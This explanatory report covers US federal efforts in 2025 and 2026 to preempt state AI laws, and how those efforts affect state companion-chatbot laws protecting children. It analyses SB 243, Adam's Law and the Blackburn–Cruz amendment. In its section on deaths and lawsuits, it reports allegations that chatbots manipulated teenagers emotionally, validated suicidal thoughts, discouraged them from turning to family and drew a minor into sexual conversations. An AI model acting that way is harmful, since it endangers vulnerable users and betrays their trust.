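# Child-safety groups and the exemption of child-protection laws from federal AI preemption

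## Which state laws protect children from AI, and what would federal preemption do to them?

State legislatures have written most of the American rules on how AI chatbots may interact with children, while Congress has debated the subject without settling it. Since May 2025, the White House and members of Congress have tried several times to stop states from enforcing AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of state rules burdens the industry. Most of the later attempts came with a promise to exempt laws that protect children. The main child-safety organisations opposed these attempts, usually even when the exemption was promised. Their reasons depend on what the state laws contain, and those laws are recent and vary considerably.

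### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The Constitution ranks federal statutes above state ones, so when Congress legislates on a subject, it can also decide how much room to leave the states. For example, California's 2025 chatbot law makes companies remind minors every three hours to take a break. A moratorium would ban states from enforcing their AI laws for a fixed number of years. California's rule would remain law, but the state could not enforce it, and Congress would not have to replace it. Congress could instead require a reminder every four hours. If that requirement were a floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, California could keep its three-hour rule. If it were a ceiling, a national standard that states may not exceed, companies could ignore California's rule and remind minors every four hours.

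Preemption bills rarely displace every state law. A savings clause specifies which state laws survive, and a carve-out exempts a particular kind of state law, in this case child-protection law. Many savings clauses spare "generally applicable" laws, which bind everyone alike and do not single out AI. For example, a consumer-fraud statute covers a dishonest chatbot company in the same way as a dishonest car dealer. Parents who sue AI companies rely largely on ordinary negligence and product-liability law, so a savings clause for generally applicable laws might leave their cases standing. A statute that applies only to companies that offer chatbots is not generally applicable, so it would need a carve-out to survive.

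### The child-safety groups

Common Sense Media, a San Francisco nonprofit known to many parents for its age ratings of films and apps, also drafts and sponsors legislation. Fairplay, in Boston, campaigns against marketing to children. ParentsSOS brings together parents who lost children to harms they trace to online platforms. Parents whose children died after using chatbots, including Megan Garcia and Matthew and Maria Raine, have also become advocates. Other groups come from the right. The conservative activist L. Brent Bozell III founded the Parents Television and Media Council in 1995 to fight indecency on television, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation began in the 1960s as a clergy-led campaign against pornography. Together, the groups have the attention of both parties.

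### Deaths, lawsuits and a survey

*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the cases that prompted the new laws. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of conversation with bots on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Her family's lawsuit alleges that the bots manipulated her emotions, encouraged her isolation and drew her into sexual conversations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months, discouraged him from turning to his family and advised him on methods. A 17-year-old in Georgia who had confided in ChatGPT died that June. An earlier Assembly paper, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), adds the case of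 Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had formed a romantic attachment to a Character.AI bot.

These accounts come mostly from complaints, which do not establish what a chatbot caused. But legislators also had chat logs, which both Assembly papers reproduce at length. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that, in response, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 and OpenAI promised parents linked accounts and alerts.

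In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, 72% had used an AI companion, and about a third used chatbots for social interaction or emotional support. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) and many legislators repeated these figures. More than half were regular users, and roughly a third of users reported bad experiences, such as discomfort with something the bot did. Common Sense Media was lobbying for a bill at the time, and its numbers are relatively high. The Assembly committee, relying on a report by Minnesota's attorney general, put use at roughly half of teenagers, with 24% using companions at least weekly and 11% daily. The estimates depend heavily on whether a survey counts ChatGPT as a companion, a question that also divided people over the Californian bills.

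### California's SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) on October 13, 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet "a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, most smart speakers and video-game characters that talk only about the game. It can cover general assistants such as ChatGPT.

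Some duties protect users of any age. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is artificial. Before letting the chatbot talk to users, the operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The operator must publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report the number of referrals each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

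When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to AI, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break, and take "reasonable measures" against sexual content. The last duty is narrower than many summaries suggest. Newsom described the law as requiring operators to prevent sexually explicit material, but the statute covers only sexually explicit images and statements directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Written erotic role-play without such statements seems to fall outside it. The operator must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

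Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, attorney's fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law also leaves every other legal duty in place, so families can still bring ordinary negligence claims.

Only part of this law is specific to children. The self-harm protocol, arguably its most important provision, protects children and adults equally, so a carve-out for "child-safety laws" might or might not cover it.

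### The bill Newsom vetoed

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and sponsored by Common Sense Media, went much further. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it would have barred companies from offering a child any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. This included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, as well as unsupervised therapy, illegal activity and erotic exchanges. It also included flattery that put the child's beliefs ahead of accuracy or safety, and putting engagement ahead of the other safeguards. From 2027, companies would have had to treat a user as a child unless they had reasonably determined otherwise.

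Compliance with SB 243 depends on whether a company took reasonable steps, while compliance with AB 1064 would have depended on what the product could do. The industry based its case against AB 1064 on that difference. In CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids* (2025), a coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Newsom to veto the bill, which it said had vague definitions and unreasonable knowledge standards. The coalition had argued to legislators that no general-purpose model could meet the bill's standard. A model that answers a question about weight loss helps most people who ask, but the same answer might encourage someone with an eating disorder, and the model cannot detect the disorder unless the user mentions it. Companies would therefore have had to block everyone under 18.

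Newsom accepted this and vetoed the bill hours after signing SB 243. He warned of an unintended "total ban" on minors' use of such tools and promised to work on another bill the next year. Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, blamed "tremendous pressure from the Big Tech Lobby" in the group's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* likewise described technology groups lobbying aggressively on both bills.

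The industry's objection is strong against a test of capability, because a system that writes open-ended text can be led to write almost anything. But Common Sense Media thought excluding minors was the right result for purpose-built companions. Months before the veto, Steyer had argued in The Hill's *The AI law moratorium isn’t dead yet* that nobody under 18 should use them. General assistants that teenagers also use for homework were the hard case. Bauer-Kahan's definition covered assistants that simulate a lasting relationship, and the Assembly's analysis used Adam Raine's version of ChatGPT as its example.

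### A ballot measure with OpenAI, and Adam's Law

Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot initiative with new bans on which AI systems children could use. OpenAI prepared a competing initiative that largely reflected existing law, according to CalMatters (2026). On January 9, 2026, the two organisations merged them into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. According to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the text, the act would have required companies to estimate or verify users' ages, provide parental controls, stop advertising aimed at children, and prevent manipulation through emotional dependency or simulated romance.

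Several of Common Sense Media's usual allies objected to the measure. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* describes a letter to lawmakers from the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy and Tech Oversight California. The two groups objected that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections, and that it covered only "severe harms" and so left out much emotional distress. John Bennett, who directs the first group, complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, and pointed out that once voters approved the measure, any change would need two-thirds of the legislature. More than two dozen organisations, including Encode AI and the Center for Humane Technology, asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure. Decrypt reported that they also objected to its limits on families' ability to bring claims.

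Common Sense Media did not address the specific points, replying only that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it. Bennett's worry about the two-thirds rule resembles the case against a federal ceiling, because in both cases a protection that helps children now can obstruct a better one later. Even business lobbyists preferred the legislature. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the debate's return to Sacramento but opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

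Common Sense Media and OpenAI halted the initiative, and legislators based SB 1119 on its framework, naming the bill Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, with OpenAI's support.

The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces SB 243's duties toward known minors with stricter ones from July 1, 2027. Operators must determine users' ages or give everyone the child protections. Before releasing a new chatbot, they must assess and reduce its risks to children. By default, a child gets one hour per session and two hours a day, with no push notifications and no memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. When an operator sees a credible and imminent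 threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent where that is safe, or connect the child to a crisis line. Independent auditors will check compliance, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue.

Adam's Law borrows much of AB 1064's list of forbidden behaviour and adds to it, with items such as expressions of romantic interest and claims to be conscious. But it requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent this behaviour. Earlier versions also imposed a duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, a form of duty of care. The final version dropped this duty, according to the official summaries at CalMatters Digital Democracy (2026).

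### Twelve states by September 2026

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists laws already in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine more due to take effect in 2027 in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Both Republican and Democratic states passed these laws, and most did so after President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

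All twelve laws require disclosure that the user is talking to AI and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add special duties toward minors, mostly reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation. The New York and Rhode Island laws do not, so it is doubtful that a carve-out for child-protection laws would cover them. At least eight other state laws cover only chatbots that offer mental-health care.

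Connecticut's law is the strictest on paper. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of listed harmful interactions, which is close to the test Newsom rejected. Once the law takes effect, it will become clearer whether companies respond by shutting out Connecticut's teenagers, as the industry predicted for California. Washington's HB 2225 requires hourly reminders for minors and lets individuals sue. Its sponsor, Lisa Callan, told reporters that she would prefer a consistent national rule "but we can't wait". Oregon's law also lets individuals sue, with damages fixed by statute, and calls for operators to follow clinical best practice when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

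*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. ITIF accepts that recent deaths show a need for regulation but argues that legislators are copying failed social-media rules, with loose definitions of harm and age checks that burden adults.

### Google and the state bills

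Companies have also worked to shape these laws. In March 2026 Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska and found that all six closely followed Oregon's new law, with similar changes that favoured the industry. Five exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exempt Meta and Google. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the strictest versions let only the state attorney general enforce the law. They narrowed when a company had to treat a user as a minor, and in Arizona the extra duties covered only minors who held an account.

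Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative proposed amendments at a Hawaii hearing. This is good evidence that Google influenced the bills, but it does not show that Google wrote them. The company did not answer Transformer's questions. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, had seen no model bill but said Google was "consistent on what they want to see". Bagchi also defended narrow rules on age, arguing that a company cannot verify that someone is a minor without intruding on privacy. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that weak laws would let legislators believe they had fixed the problem. Arizona's governor vetoed the bill there. The other five states had companion-chatbot laws by September, some after amendments.

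A federal ceiling would affect the twelve states unevenly. If it required disclosure and crisis referral, most of them would lose little on those two points. States would lose the provisions that go further than other states' laws, such as Connecticut's capability test and California's two-hour daily limit. Families in Washington and Oregon could lose their right to sue. A moratorium without a carve-out would stop states from enforcing even the duties that all twelve share.

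## Why did the groups reject the 2025 moratorium even after it exempted child-safety laws?

The first federal attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws was a ten-year moratorium with no exemption for child-safety laws. The child-safety groups opposed it from the start. In late June 2025, two Republican senators rewrote it to exempt laws on child online safety, and most of the same groups rejected the new version within a day. They objected mainly that the exemption came with a condition that laws written specifically for AI would probably not have met.

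### Two versions of a ten-year ban

House Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. The text in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It defined the last term as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that influences or replaces a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation. That definition probably covered the algorithms that choose what teenagers see on social media.

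The bill exempted state laws that promoted AI, generally applicable laws that treated AI like other systems with comparable functions, and any provision that carried a criminal penalty. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the criminal exemption was a late change before the House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. That exemption would have preserved criminal laws against AI-generated sexual images of children, but it would have done little to protect state chatbot laws, which rely mostly on civil duties and lawsuits. The bill was also loosely drafted. It joined the first two exceptions with "and", so read literally, it exempted a consumer-fraud law only if the law's main purpose was to help companies deploy AI.

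Senate Republicans had to redesign the moratorium because they were passing the bill through reconciliation. This budget procedure avoids the filibuster but, as Inside Privacy explains, excludes provisions that mainly concern non-budgetary policy. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal funding. His June 5 draft, published in full in *In Congress* (2025) by the advocacy group TCAI, added $500 million to the federal program that funds broadband construction in the states and barred states that enforced their AI laws from receiving the program's grants. The draft exempted generally applicable laws without requiring equal treatment of AI, but it dropped the exemption for criminal penalties. Axios (2025) reported that by June 23 Cruz's committee had renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and the Senate parliamentarian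 had approved it.

Senators disagreed about how much money a state could lose. According to Broadband Breakfast, Cruz maintained that only states that accepted part of the $500 million, an average of less than $10 million per state, would have to comply. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the Commerce Department could also take back broadband grants it had already awarded. Bullock and Arnold (2025) largely agreed with her in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI. They found that a state that took the new money and then broke the moratorium, even unintentionally, could lose its share of the broadband program's original $42.45 billion. They also thought companies could probably sue a state directly to block enforcement.

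Business groups supported the moratorium. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, the National Association of Manufacturers warned that a patchwork of state rules "could stifle innovation", and the National Retail Federation endorsed a pause on existing and future state laws.

### The case against a ban with no carve-out

On May 21, the day before the House vote, Common Sense Media, Encode AI, Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance led 77 organisations in a letter to congressional leaders. The signatories objected that Congress would wipe out state laws "without putting new federal protections in place" (quoted in Common Sense Media, 2025). They also said the provision was so broad that states could no longer legislate on sexualised AI companions, social-media algorithms or whistleblower protections.

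The letter slightly overstated the second point, because the House text exempted some laws and barred states only from enforcing AI laws, not from passing them. The letter was essentially right about companion chatbots, because a civil duty that applies only to AI systems fit none of the exceptions.

James Steyer of Common Sense Media compared the moratorium to the years when Congress left social media alone and companies used children "as guinea pigs". He also argued that it was policy and did not belong in a budget bill. Haley Hinkle, policy counsel at Fairplay, said that children already faced risks and could not wait a decade. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance argued that a ban on state rules would give technology companies "all the leverage to stop federal legislation". Companies that already face state laws have a reason to want a national law, and a moratorium would remove much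 of that reason.

Conservatives made similar objections. In *U.S. Senate Must Reject AI Moratorium Provision in Budget Bill* (2025), Melissa Henson, vice president of the Parents Television and Media Council, called the provision a "Big Tech handout" and said the industry did not deserve blanket protection from liability. She cited Meta's chatbot, which could hold sexually explicit conversations with children.

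The groups were mostly defending laws that did not exist yet. California's SB 243 was still a bill, and most of the other state companion-chatbot laws came later. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell's staff listed Maine's newly passed law against passing off chatbots as human, along with measures other states were still considering: a New York rule on suicide hotlines, a Minnesota ban on minors' recreational use of companion chatbots, and a North Carolina "duty of loyalty" that chatbot platforms would owe their users. If such laws could not be enforced for ten years, legislators would have had little reason to finish the bills.

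### The poll and the petition

Common Sense Media also commissioned the research firm Echelon Insights to poll 1,022 voters. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports that 81% of voters, including 78% of Republicans, agreed with a statement about the risks of AI. But the statement included the groups' own argument that "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". Similarly, 70% said Congress should not prohibit state AI regulation "because it could roll back protections for kids and teens".

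When asked a plainer question about a budget provision that would preempt state AI regulation for ten years, a smaller majority of voters, 59%, opposed it. Republicans opposed it by 50% to 31%. An opponent of the moratorium paid for the poll and chose the questions, so these lower figures are safer to use. They still show that the provision was unpopular with voters of the party proposing it. The poll came out on May 29, a month before anyone offered an exemption for child-safety laws, so it doesn't measure voters' views of that exemption.

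By June 17 more than 60,000 people had signed a petition against the moratorium, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others helped organise it, with support from parents' groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction.

### The Blackburn–Cruz amendment

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had worked for years on children's online safety. She also wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which stops people from using AI to copy musicians' voices. On June 27 her office said she would try to strike the moratorium after "repeated attempts" to reach a solution with Cruz, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Two days later they had a deal. Blackburn told Axios (2025) that Cruz had agreed to exempt state laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals".

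The official text is in the Congressional Record (2025). It changed the moratorium in three main ways:

| | House, May | Senate draft, June 5 | Blackburn–Cruz, June 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| States affected | All | States seeking federal broadband grants | States accepting part of the $500 million |
| Generally applicable laws | Exempt if they treat AI like comparable systems | Exempt | Exempt if they place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
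| Child online safety laws | Not named | Not named | Named as an example of generally applicable law |
| Criminal penalties | Exempt | No exemption | No exemption |

The shorter term was a real concession, though the five-year moratorium would still have lasted until mid-2030. The amendment also replaced the "and" in the House bill and the June 5 draft with "or", so a generally applicable law no longer had to promote AI to be exempt.

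The new list of exempt laws covered unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also covered the common law, the judge-made rules that include negligence. But these were only examples of an existing exemption, listed after the words "a generally applicable law or regulation, such as". To be exempt, a law also had to be able to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" in order to "reasonably effectuate" its broader purposes.

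### Applying the test to a chatbot law

If California had accepted the money and a company had later challenged SB 243, the state's companion-chatbot law, a court would have had to answer five questions.

1. Does the law regulate AI? SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system, so it does.
2. Is its main purpose and effect to promote AI, or to speed up permits and similar procedures? It is not.
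3. Does it impose a substantive requirement on AI? The suicide protocol affects how the chatbot must perform, the annual report is a documentation requirement, and the right to sue creates civil liability.
4. Does that requirement come from a generally applicable law? SB 243 binds only companies that offer companion chatbots. A strict court would stop here and block the law. A more generous one might reason that Congress had named child online safety in order to exempt all such laws, including those aimed at AI.
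5. Does the law avoid an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI? All of SB 243's costs fall on AI companies. If "disproportionate" means heavier on AI than on other products, the law fails. If the court instead weighed the cost against the purpose, it might decide that referring a suicidal teenager to a crisis line is a small burden.

SB 243 could therefore survive only if the court took the generous view on both points. The company could also have argued that the suicide protocol, which covers adults too, was not a child online safety law. California's one good reply would have been that the amendment barred states from enforcing laws and did not mention private plaintiffs. SB 243 relies largely on lawsuits by injured users, so the company would have had to show that those lawsuits were a form of state enforcement.

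### Which reading the wording favours

*The AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), a second commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, reached a similar conclusion within hours of the amendment's release. Its main example was the ELVIS Act, which almost exclusively targets AI and so likely burdens it disproportionately. Much depended on whether the burden condition applied to the whole list or only to its last item, the common law. Arnold and Bullock pointed to a comma between the common law and the condition, which suggests that the condition applies to the whole list. They added that common law is general and unlikely to burden AI more than other things, so a condition that applied to it alone would have little purpose.

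The end of the sentence supports Arnold and Bullock's reading. It refers to the purposes of "the law or regulation", which repeats the words that introduce the list and fits a statute better than a body of common law. They acknowledge that courts treat conditions at the end of a list inconsistently, but their reading is the more natural one. They also expected companies to sue over the phrase whichever reading was correct.

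The free-market R Street Institute defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. Its analyst argued that the new language "clarifies what was already true", because the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws and the amendment only named a few kinds. The analyst dismissed fears about the burden condition and predicted the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI regulations as general laws.

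R Street was right about the list, which seriously undermines Blackburn's description of the deal. If the amendment only named laws that were already exempt, it added no protection for laws aimed at AI, which include most state rules on companion chatbots. R Street and the Institute for Law and AI disagreed about the burden condition, but a law like SB 243 would probably have lost under either account.

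R Street's defence is weaker for laws that really are general. The June 5 draft exempted these laws whatever burden they imposed, but the amendment added a test for undue burden. The labour federation AFL-CIO therefore called the new version "dangerously worse" in one respect, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The federation warned that a company might now escape even long-standing common law, such as negligence, by showing that the burden was undue.

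Cantwell went further and said the amendment would affect thousands of pending cases against social-media companies, including those of bereaved families. This is doubtful for the families' cases, again because the text restricted enforcement by states. Her claim is more plausible for the lawsuit that dozens of state attorneys general had brought against Meta over features they considered addictive.

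### The groups' answer

On June 30 Common Sense Media (2025) rejected the amendment. Steyer said the senators had written it without his organisation's input and released it late the night before. He argued that it would undermine the years of work Common Sense Media had done with both senators on national protections for children.

Common Sense Media, Encode AI, the Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation led a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) that wrote to the Senate the same day. The signatories included ParentsSOS, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Institute for Family Studies and several foundations that parents had set up in memory of their children, as well as the NAACP, Greenpeace and the Music Artists Coalition.

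In their letter, the groups mainly argued that many of these laws fell outside the exemption because states had written them in response to problems created by AI and algorithms, so the laws "burden AI systems by design." This is their strongest point because it applies to almost any law on companion chatbots, however modest. Their claim that states would have to prove there was no undue burden was less accurate. The amendment did not specify who had to prove what, although a state might well have had to defend its law in court.

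The coalition also thought the moratorium would fail to end the patchwork of state AI laws. States with AI laws and healthy budgets would probably refuse their share of $500 million, so the moratorium would bind only the states that needed the money. The coalition also feared that Congress would extend a temporary ban until it became permanent. These objections would have remained even if Cruz had deleted the burden condition.

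### Blackburn's withdrawal and the vote

Blackburn abandoned the deal that day. She told Axios that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She did not reject preemption in principle, but said Congress should first pass a privacy law and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), her bill to make online platforms take reasonable steps to prevent harm to minors. She returned to this idea in a 2026 legislative package.

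Cruz then withdrew the amendment on the Senate floor. According to the Congressional Record, he said that it had "protected kids", that Trump had called it a terrific agreement, and that it would have passed easily. He suggested that the Senate use a voice vote to adopt Blackburn's motion to strike the whole moratorium, since many colleagues would prefer not to vote on it. Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against striking it. The House approved the bill without the moratorium on July 3, and Trump signed it the next day.

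The child-safety groups' best claim to have influenced this outcome concerns Blackburn. If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, four Republicans would have to join them, and Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counts Blackburn as one of four who had vocally opposed it from the beginning. Her support for the deal could have left the opponents one vote short. She changed her mind on the day the groups published their objections, for reasons similar to theirs.

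But she had heard similar objections from many others. Dozens of state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress in mid-May (Fortune, 2025), several days before the groups' first letter. Seventeen Republican governors later did the same. Unions, songwriters and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon also attacked the compromise. The House had first passed the bill by a single vote, and members including Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia threatened to oppose the final version if the moratorium stayed in.

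The senators' explanations do not show how much the groups contributed to the moratorium's defeat. On the floor, Blackburn praised states for protecting children, but she named governors, state legislators, attorneys general and House members as the people who needed a better compromise. Cruz blamed China, Democratic politicians, transgender groups and Randi Weingarten, whose teachers' union had signed the coalition's letter. He did not mention a child-safety organisation. The groups probably helped make the exemption look inadequate to a senator who cared about children's safety, but there is no good evidence that they could have defeated the moratorium alone.

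Opposition to preemption was also weaker than the 99 votes suggest. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium after the deal collapsed, and he soon promised to reintroduce it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, attributes the defeat to how Republicans fitted the proposal to reconciliation rules, rather than to near-unanimous Senate opposition to a ban on state AI laws.

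## Does the December 2025 executive order spare state child-safety laws?

In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to withhold money from states that have them. The order exempts child-safety laws from only one of its measures, a recommendation to Congress. By December 2026 the administration had apparently not sued over any state law on children and AI. But it had pressed Utah to drop a bill that included child-protection duties, and its recommendation to Congress described the exemption more narrowly than the order had.

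### A defence bill and a leaked draft

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the must-pass annual defence bill. On November 19, more than 250 organisations wrote to Congress opposing this. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) lists the Children's Advocacy Institute, Mozilla and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the signatories. The organisations warned that preemption would invalidate protections for children's privacy and transparency rules for chatbots, "even those that are uncontroversial". Congress left preemption out of the bill, the second time that year the proposal had failed, according to the Center for American Progress.

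A draft executive order leaked on the day of the letter. According to Broadband Breakfast (2025), it would have made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The draft had no exemption for child-safety laws. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn noted in *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* that the White House added one before Trump signed the final order on December 11.

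### How the order works

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress gave it, can override a state law. Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore relies on lawsuits, funding and agency statements. Its stated policy is to sustain American dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". The table shows how each measure might affect SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law.

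| Section | Who acts | Task | Possible effect on SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | A lawsuit against California |
| 4 | Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | A place on the list, perhaps because of its disclosure duties |
| 5 | Commerce and other agencies | Restrict broadband money and consider restricting other grants | Loss of funds for California |
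| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a federal disclosure standard | Preemption of conflicting disclosure duties |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal law preempts state laws that alter AI's "truthful outputs" | A challenge to its limits on what chatbots may tell users |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Recommend a preemption law to Congress | Exempt, if it counts as child safety |

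Most of these measures are tied to Commerce's list. Commerce can refer a listed law to the task force, and the state that passed it loses access to "non-deployment" funds, the broadband money left over after network construction. The FCC's 90-day deadline starts only when the list appears. Agencies must also consider requiring states with conflicting AI laws to promise not to enforce them while receiving the agencies' other discretionary grants. This condition would work much like the moratorium the Senate rejected in July.

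At a minimum, Commerce must list laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. SB 243 requires disclosures, but the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) could not tell whether it or New York's companion law would be on the list.

The task force may argue that a state law is preempted by existing federal regulations, unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, or is otherwise unlawful. The Center for American Progress traces the commerce argument to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and quotes the Institute for Law and AI, which considered it "legally meritless" against the laws named in the leaked draft. The Center expected the order to work mainly as a threat. A state that wins in court may still spend years defending its law, and legislators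 elsewhere may decide that a similar bill is not worth the litigation.

### What section 8(b) exempts

The child-safety exemption is in section 8(b). Under it, the recommendation to Congress "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" several subjects, including "child safety protections", data centres, state governments' own use of AI, and "other topics as shall be determined".

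The exemption binds only the two advisers who write the recommendation. Sections 3 to 7 contain no similar exemption, so the order still allows the task force to sue over a child-safety law and Commerce to list one. Congress may also ignore the recommendation and preempt child-safety laws.

The words "otherwise lawful" further limit the exemption. They may mean only that the advisers need not protect a law that is unconstitutional anyway. But the task force exists to challenge laws that the Attorney General considers unlawful, so even if section 8(b) applied to it, the Justice Department could say that any law it wanted to challenge was not "otherwise lawful" and so not exempt.

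The order also doesn't define "child safety protections". A ban on sexual chatbot conversations with minors clearly qualifies. SB 243's suicide protocol is a less clear case because it also covers adults. A state that disagreed with the administration's interpretation would have little recourse, since under section 9 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the federal government.

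The wording of section 8(b) does, however, cover "State AI laws", including those written specifically for AI, and it has no burden test like the one in the Blackburn–Cruz amendment of June 2025. If Congress copied the section into a statute, most of SB 243's duties toward minors would probably survive.

### Sacks's assurance and the groups' replies

Before the order's release, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, tried to reassure critics in a post that the Center for American Progress reproduces. He listed child safety first among four concerns that he said the White House had heard and would respect. But he explained that "preemption would not apply to generally applicable state laws", such as those that make online platforms protect children from predators and sexually explicit material. Companion-chatbot laws apply only to AI, so even taken at face value, the assurance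 did not clearly cover them.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, supported the order and interpreted it more narrowly. In *An America First Federal AI Framework*, the institute urged the government to target only "the most egregious state excesses", meaning laws such as Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. It praised transparency and child-safety laws in Utah and Arkansas and wanted federal standards to build on them. It also proposed that Congress prohibit chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide or sex with minors. These positions were close to those of the child-safety groups, but the institute trusted the administration to choose carefully which state laws to target.

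Lawyers at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) explained in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* that the exemption applied only to section 8, and that a state with a child-safety law could still face a lawsuit or lose funding. They also noted that the Commerce Department had to consult the president's AI advisers but no child-safety advocates. NCOSE misquoted the order's term for the laws on Commerce's list as "overly burdensome" instead of "onerous", but this doesn't affect its argument, because the order doesn't define "onerous" either. NCOSE was pleased that the order did not penalise every state AI law, and asked supporters to write to both departments in defence of child-safety laws.

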